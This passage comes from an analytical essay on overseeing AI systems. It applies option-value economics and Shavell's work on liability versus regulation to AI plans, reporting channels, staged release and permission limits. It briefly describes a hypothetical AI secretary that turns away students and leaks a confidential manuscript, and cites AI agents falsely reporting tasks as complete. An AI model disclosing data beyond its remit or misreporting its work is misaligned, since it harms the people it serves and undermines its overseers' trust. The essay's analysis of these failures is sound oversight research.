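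Economists worked out how an irreversible choice differs from an ordinary one in 1974, mainly in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a paper by Claude Henry. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a piece of land that its owner can develop now, develop later or leave alone. Development is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how valuable the untouched land will turn out to be. If the owner waits, that information will arrive while both choices are still open. Analysts, including Fisher, often ignored this and compared the average benefits of building and not building as if no more information would arrive.

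The same reasoning applies to a plan drafted by an AI system. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of being bad, and that it gains 10 if it is good and loses 100 if it is bad, in thousands of dollars or any other measure of benefit. The manager can reject the plan, carry it out and rely on reports, or first run a trial that reduces the benefit by 2 but reveals whether the plan is bad.

| Choice | Result if the plan is good (90%) | Result if the plan is bad (10%) | Expected value |
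| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry it out, and reports allow 90% of the loss to be recovered | 10 | −10 | 8 |
| Carry it out, and nothing is recoverable | 10 | −100 | −1 |
| Run the trial, then carry out only a good plan | 8 | −2 | 7 |
| Reject it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If reports can recover 90% of the loss, the manager does better to skip the trial and respond to complaints. If they can recover nothing, the plan is worth testing but not worth carrying out untested. The two approaches are equally good when reports recover 80% of the loss, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. In this example, a reporting channel that recovers half of a loss is useful but a poor substitute for a trial.

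Fisher's formula sets the most that the manager should pay for a perfect trial at the expected value of choosing after learning the truth, minus the expected value of the best choice without learning it. When nothing is recoverable, the first value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and the second is 0, because the manager would reject the plan, so the trial is worth up to 9. When reports recover 90% of the loss, the second value rises to 8 and the trial is worth at most 9 − 8 = 1, which is less than it costs. A manager who cares only about the average outcome would make the same choices, so the result does not depend on a cautious temperament.

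Waiting is valuable only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. According to the OECD, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. If the clinic held each new schedule for a week without showing it to anyone, it would delay the schedule without catching any errors.

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Sunstein contrasts two attitudes to uncertainty, "wait and learn" and "act, then learn." If governments study climate change before spending heavily to limit it, as some people have argued they should, greenhouse gases build up in the meantime, and some stay in the air for centuries. Delay preserves the option of keeping the money but gives up the option of preventing that buildup. If the clinic's handmade schedules were already delaying urgent visits, a three-month trial of better software would likewise prolong the harm for every patient outside the trial.

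Economists also disagree about how general the argument is. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that the 1974 papers covered all-or-nothing choices and choices whose benefits rise in proportion to their size. Later economists studied how much to commit, such as how large a factory to build, and concluded that the prospect of learning more does not always favor a smaller first step. Narain and colleagues reply that the effect holds more widely than those economists thought, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. The dispute matters for AI systems because most decisions about them involve scale, such as how many clinics get the software in the first month.

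The value of waiting may also be small compared with ordinary errors in measuring costs and benefits. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but correctly valuing the forest's benefits to other countries mattered considerably more. A clinic that has never measured how late visits harm its patients should probably do that first.

### Liability after harm or rules before it

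Most legal systems combine responses to harm with rules meant to prevent it. In tort law, a person who has been harmed can sue whoever caused the harm, so legal action starts with the affected party, as it does with a fire alarm. A regulator instead sets safety standards that everyone must meet in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two and finds that the better choice depends on four things:

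- whether the regulator or the private parties know more about the risk
- whether the party responsible could pay for all the harm
- whether anyone would actually sue
- what each system costs to run.

The first of these often favors liability, because a company usually knows its own product better than a regulator does and has a reason to use that knowledge if it expects to pay for any harm. Shavell (2012) shows that a negligence rule, under which courts ask whether someone took enough care, also has a built-in cost advantage, because courts don't have to examine anyone's behavior until harm occurs. McCubbins and Schwartz's fire alarms save effort for much the same reason.

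However, liability often gives companies too little incentive to take care, because they may not be sued or may be unable to pay for all the harm they cause. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) describes a company choosing how much to spend on care. Ideally, it would weigh that spending against the whole harm, h. But if its assets are only y and the chance of being sued is q, it acts as if an accident would cost q times h or q times y, whichever is smaller.

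Suppose a small company's AI system could cause $200 million of harm, the company has $20 million, and the victims would have a 50% chance of suing. The company will expect an accident to cost it 0.5 × $20 million, or $10 million. A safety measure that lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth $2 million to society but only $100,000 to the company. If the measure costs $500,000, the company won't pay for it.

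Better reporting can fix only part of this. Shavell notes that victims may not sue over damage to health or the environment because the harm is hard to trace or spread thinly across many people. Reports can help with both problems by linking many small harms to one source. But even if reports made a lawsuit certain, the safety measure would be worth only $200,000 to this company, because it still couldn't pay more than $20 million.

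Shavell (1986) called this *The Judgment Proof Problem*, after the legal term for people who cannot pay what a court orders. It affects large firms as well as individuals, since a firm can cause harm that exceeds even substantial assets. Shavell (2005) adds that such parties take up risky activities too often, because they keep all the gain and bear only part of the expected loss. Possible remedies include requiring them to hold minimum assets or buy liability insurance. Insurance might work for the clinic's supplier, whose product could cause many injuries of a familiar kind. It seems less likely to work for a plan that could remove a country's courts or kill a large share of its people, since there might be no insurer left to pay and no court to order payment.

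Regulation has a different weakness because the regulator cannot see how risky each company is. In Shavell's 1983 model, it therefore has to set one standard for all companies, which demands too much care from the safest and too little from the most dangerous. Combining regulation with liability usually works best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need with regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. But if lawsuits are unlikely enough, or companies' assets are small enough, liability adds nothing and companies take only the care the standard requires.

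This supports relying on reports and lawsuits for harms that a company can pay for and victims can trace, such as wrong charges or damaged property. For lasting harm to many people, it supports rules that apply beforehand.

Rules set in advance can encourage useful activity. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make mistakes, so a careful company may still lose a lawsuit and may decide not to enter the business. It might go ahead if meeting a known standard reduced or eliminated the penalties it faced. For AI, the trade-off would be that a company that met the standard and could no longer be sued would have less reason to look for harms the regulator had not thought of, and less to fear from reports about them.

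### How far reporting can still help

Reports of near misses can lead a developer to correct a fault before it does lasting damage. Sidhu and colleagues observe that established high-risk industries routinely collect such reports to detect problems, and that no widely adopted system does this for AI.

Even with such a system, the warning might come too late. Suppose a fault produces ten near misses for every injury, at random times, and staff report 5% of the near misses. They will file an average of 0.5 reports per injury, so the chance that a report comes before the first injury is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one in three. If staff reported half of the near misses, the chance would be about 83%. These estimates depend on the developer acting on a single report and on the fault recurring in a similar form. Recurrence is a reasonable assumption for a monthly schedule, but a hospital closure happens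 once, and there may be no earlier, milder version of it to learn from.

Developers can also release a system in stages, so that its first mistakes affect few people. This works only if the harm appears in the trial group before the next stage begins and somebody notices it. If a fault injures one user in 1,000, there is a 63% chance that it injures at least one person in a trial with 1,000 users. But if only 6% of injuries lead to a report, the typical rate in the drug studies, the chance of receiving even one report is about 6%. A developer that expands the release whenever it receives no reports would therefore usually expand a system with this fault.

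A small trial is still worth running because it makes active checking practical. The clinic could telephone all 1,000 patients, which would be impossible with a million. Checking won't help if the harm takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. Releasing in stages also does little to limit harm that a single copy can cause. A developer that gives a model's weights to ten outside groups has to trust all ten, because any one of them could publish the weights.

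The prospect of complaints can also deter bad decisions, but only if overseers can reverse or punish them, as McCubbins and colleagues argued. When an act is irreversible, only punishment remains, and Shavell's limits apply to it. The person who approved the plan may have changed jobs, and the company may be bankrupt. Even when overseers could reverse a decision, they may no longer agree to do so, because those who gain from the new status quo will resist. Deterrence is weakest when the plan removes the people who would complain, because the more of them it removes, the fewer complaints its author has to expect.

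A better reply is that many harms build up slowly, so a report made after the harm has begun can still prevent most of it. Suppose the loss of 100 in the earlier example accumulates evenly over 100 days and stops when somebody corrects the system. A correction after 10 days prevents 90% of the loss, which makes relying on reports worth 8. With a correction after 20 days, it is worth 7, the same as running the trial, and after 60 days it is worth only 3. In this example, a reporting channel is better than a trial only if the harm is corrected less than 20 days after it starts, and the March version of GPT-4o lasted more than four months.

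Slow harms also tend to be the hardest to notice. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe an imaginary AI secretary that manages the mail and calendar of a professor who leads a research group. The secretary has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full afternoon or a late request. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. It also forwards an unpublished manuscript to several colleagues, each with a reason to see it, until the confidential work has circulated widely. The professor could reschedule the students but could not undo the disclosure. Baum and colleagues conclude that reviewing each action would defeat the purpose of having the secretary, while reviewing overall patterns may reveal the harm only after it has happened.

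### Controls before a plan takes effect

When a report would come too late, the closest substitute is an objection to the plan before it is carried out. American environmental law has a procedure of this kind. Sunstein notes that the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve, and that courts have insisted that agencies prepare these statements early enough to influence the decision. An organization could similarly require an AI system to list the irreversible steps in a plan, and then give the people affected time to comment on them. Someone would need to check the list, because a system that has overlooked a danger in its plan may well leave it off the list too.

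People can object only to what they can see. Texting patients their proposed dates would not show them that the schedule delays follow-up visits overall. Publishing the average wait for each type of visit under the old and new schedules would help. Somebody then has to read the comments, and the best-organized groups will probably write most of them. Comment periods also take time, so they suit a hospital closure better than last-minute rebooking.

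A delay before execution is simpler, because it needs no public process. A system could mark patient records for deletion and wait 30 days before deleting them. This works well when somebody is likely to miss the records within that time, but it would not catch the loss of a record that a doctor needs once every five years. Delays also add up. Waiting a day at each step of a 20-step plan adds almost three weeks, and the organization will be tempted to remove the delays that have never caught a problem.

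Limiting what the system can do without permission is more direct. Baum and colleagues recommend that whoever is in charge of an AI agent decide beforehand what it may do on its own and when it must stop and ask a person. An agent might be allowed to draft messages but not to send attachments outside the organization. Some conditions can cover patterns that a person approving one action at a time would miss. For example, the professor could tell the secretary to stop and ask after turning away three students in a week.

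Such limits work only if something enforces them. Baum and colleagues cite a test of AI agents that found 11 kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when it was not. Restrictions outside the model, such as an account without permission to delete files, do not depend on the agent understanding or obeying an instruction. But people can set them up wrongly, as happened before several of the 2026 intrusions. Requests for permission also bring back the problem of the busy manager, who will soon approve everything after a glance if the agent asks 50 times a day. An organization therefore has to reserve these requests for steps that are hard to reverse.

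An organization can also appoint an advocate for people who are absent, such as patients who don't know that software chose their dates. Before the clinic adopted a schedule, the advocate could examine the waiting times for all patients, which no single patient can do. Baum and colleagues argue that affected people need recognized standing to challenge what a system does, and the resources to do so. An advocate without a budget or access to records could do little. The advocate also needs some power, such as the right to delay a plan for two weeks.

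There are good reasons to doubt such advocates: nobody elected them, they may misjudge what patients want, and they depend on whoever pays them. If the hospital group employs the advocate, a cost-cutting plan can eliminate the job. For plans that could silence the people who would object, the advocate should work for an outside body, with funding that the plan cannot affect. This is slower and more expensive, and few organizations would accept it for routine scheduling.

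#### Do these controls also depend on foreseeing the harm?

A critic could object that all these measures depend on somebody knowing in advance which facts to publish, which actions to restrict and which absent groups need an advocate. Complaints don't require this foresight, because a patient can report a harm that nobody had imagined. Baum and colleagues accept that no one can specify everything in advance, and they recommend writing down what people can foresee, then inspecting what the agent did and revising the rules. This is sensible for harms that recur, but the revision comes too late to prevent an irreversible harm the first time it happens.

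The objection matters a great deal in practice, because a trial that tests for the wrong harms may catch very few bad plans. In the earlier example, a perfect trial made the plan worth 7. If the trial caught only half of the bad plans, the value would fall to 2. If it caught fewer than 30%, rejecting the plan would be better than running the trial.

However, people can often tell that an act is irreversible without knowing what harm it might do. They can back up every record without predicting which deleted one a doctor will need. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, similarly recommends that when regulators do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they pay for an "option" to prevent it later. The clinic could buy such an option by keeping its old booking software running for six months and making sure that a few receptionists can still build a schedule by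 hand. It would pay for two systems and might never need the old one.

When even that is impossible, the only choice left is to wait. Baum and colleagues argue that organizations should defer using a high-risk AI agent if overseeing it effectively requires controls that nobody can yet build. Whether this is right depends on how likely the plan is to go wrong. If the gains and losses are the same as before and nothing can be recovered, carrying out an untested plan breaks even when it has about a 9% chance of being bad. At 8%, deferral gives up an expected gain of 1.2, and at 10% it avoids an expected loss of 1. Hardly anyone can estimate the risk of a new system that precisely, but wrongly deferring a good plan forgoes a gain of 10, while wrongly carrying out a bad one loses 100. An organization that defers can also reverse that decision later.

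Irreversible effects are not always easy to recognize, though. Deleting records or publishing a model's weights is plainly hard to reverse, and a rule can single out such acts. An appointment date looks easy to reverse because a receptionist can change it in seconds. But a delayed visit can permanently harm the patient, and the scheduling system has no data on that harm. Requiring a nurse's approval for any follow-up visit later than the doctor requested would prevent most of the harm, but someone who understands the patients' illnesses would have to propose this rule before the software goes into use.
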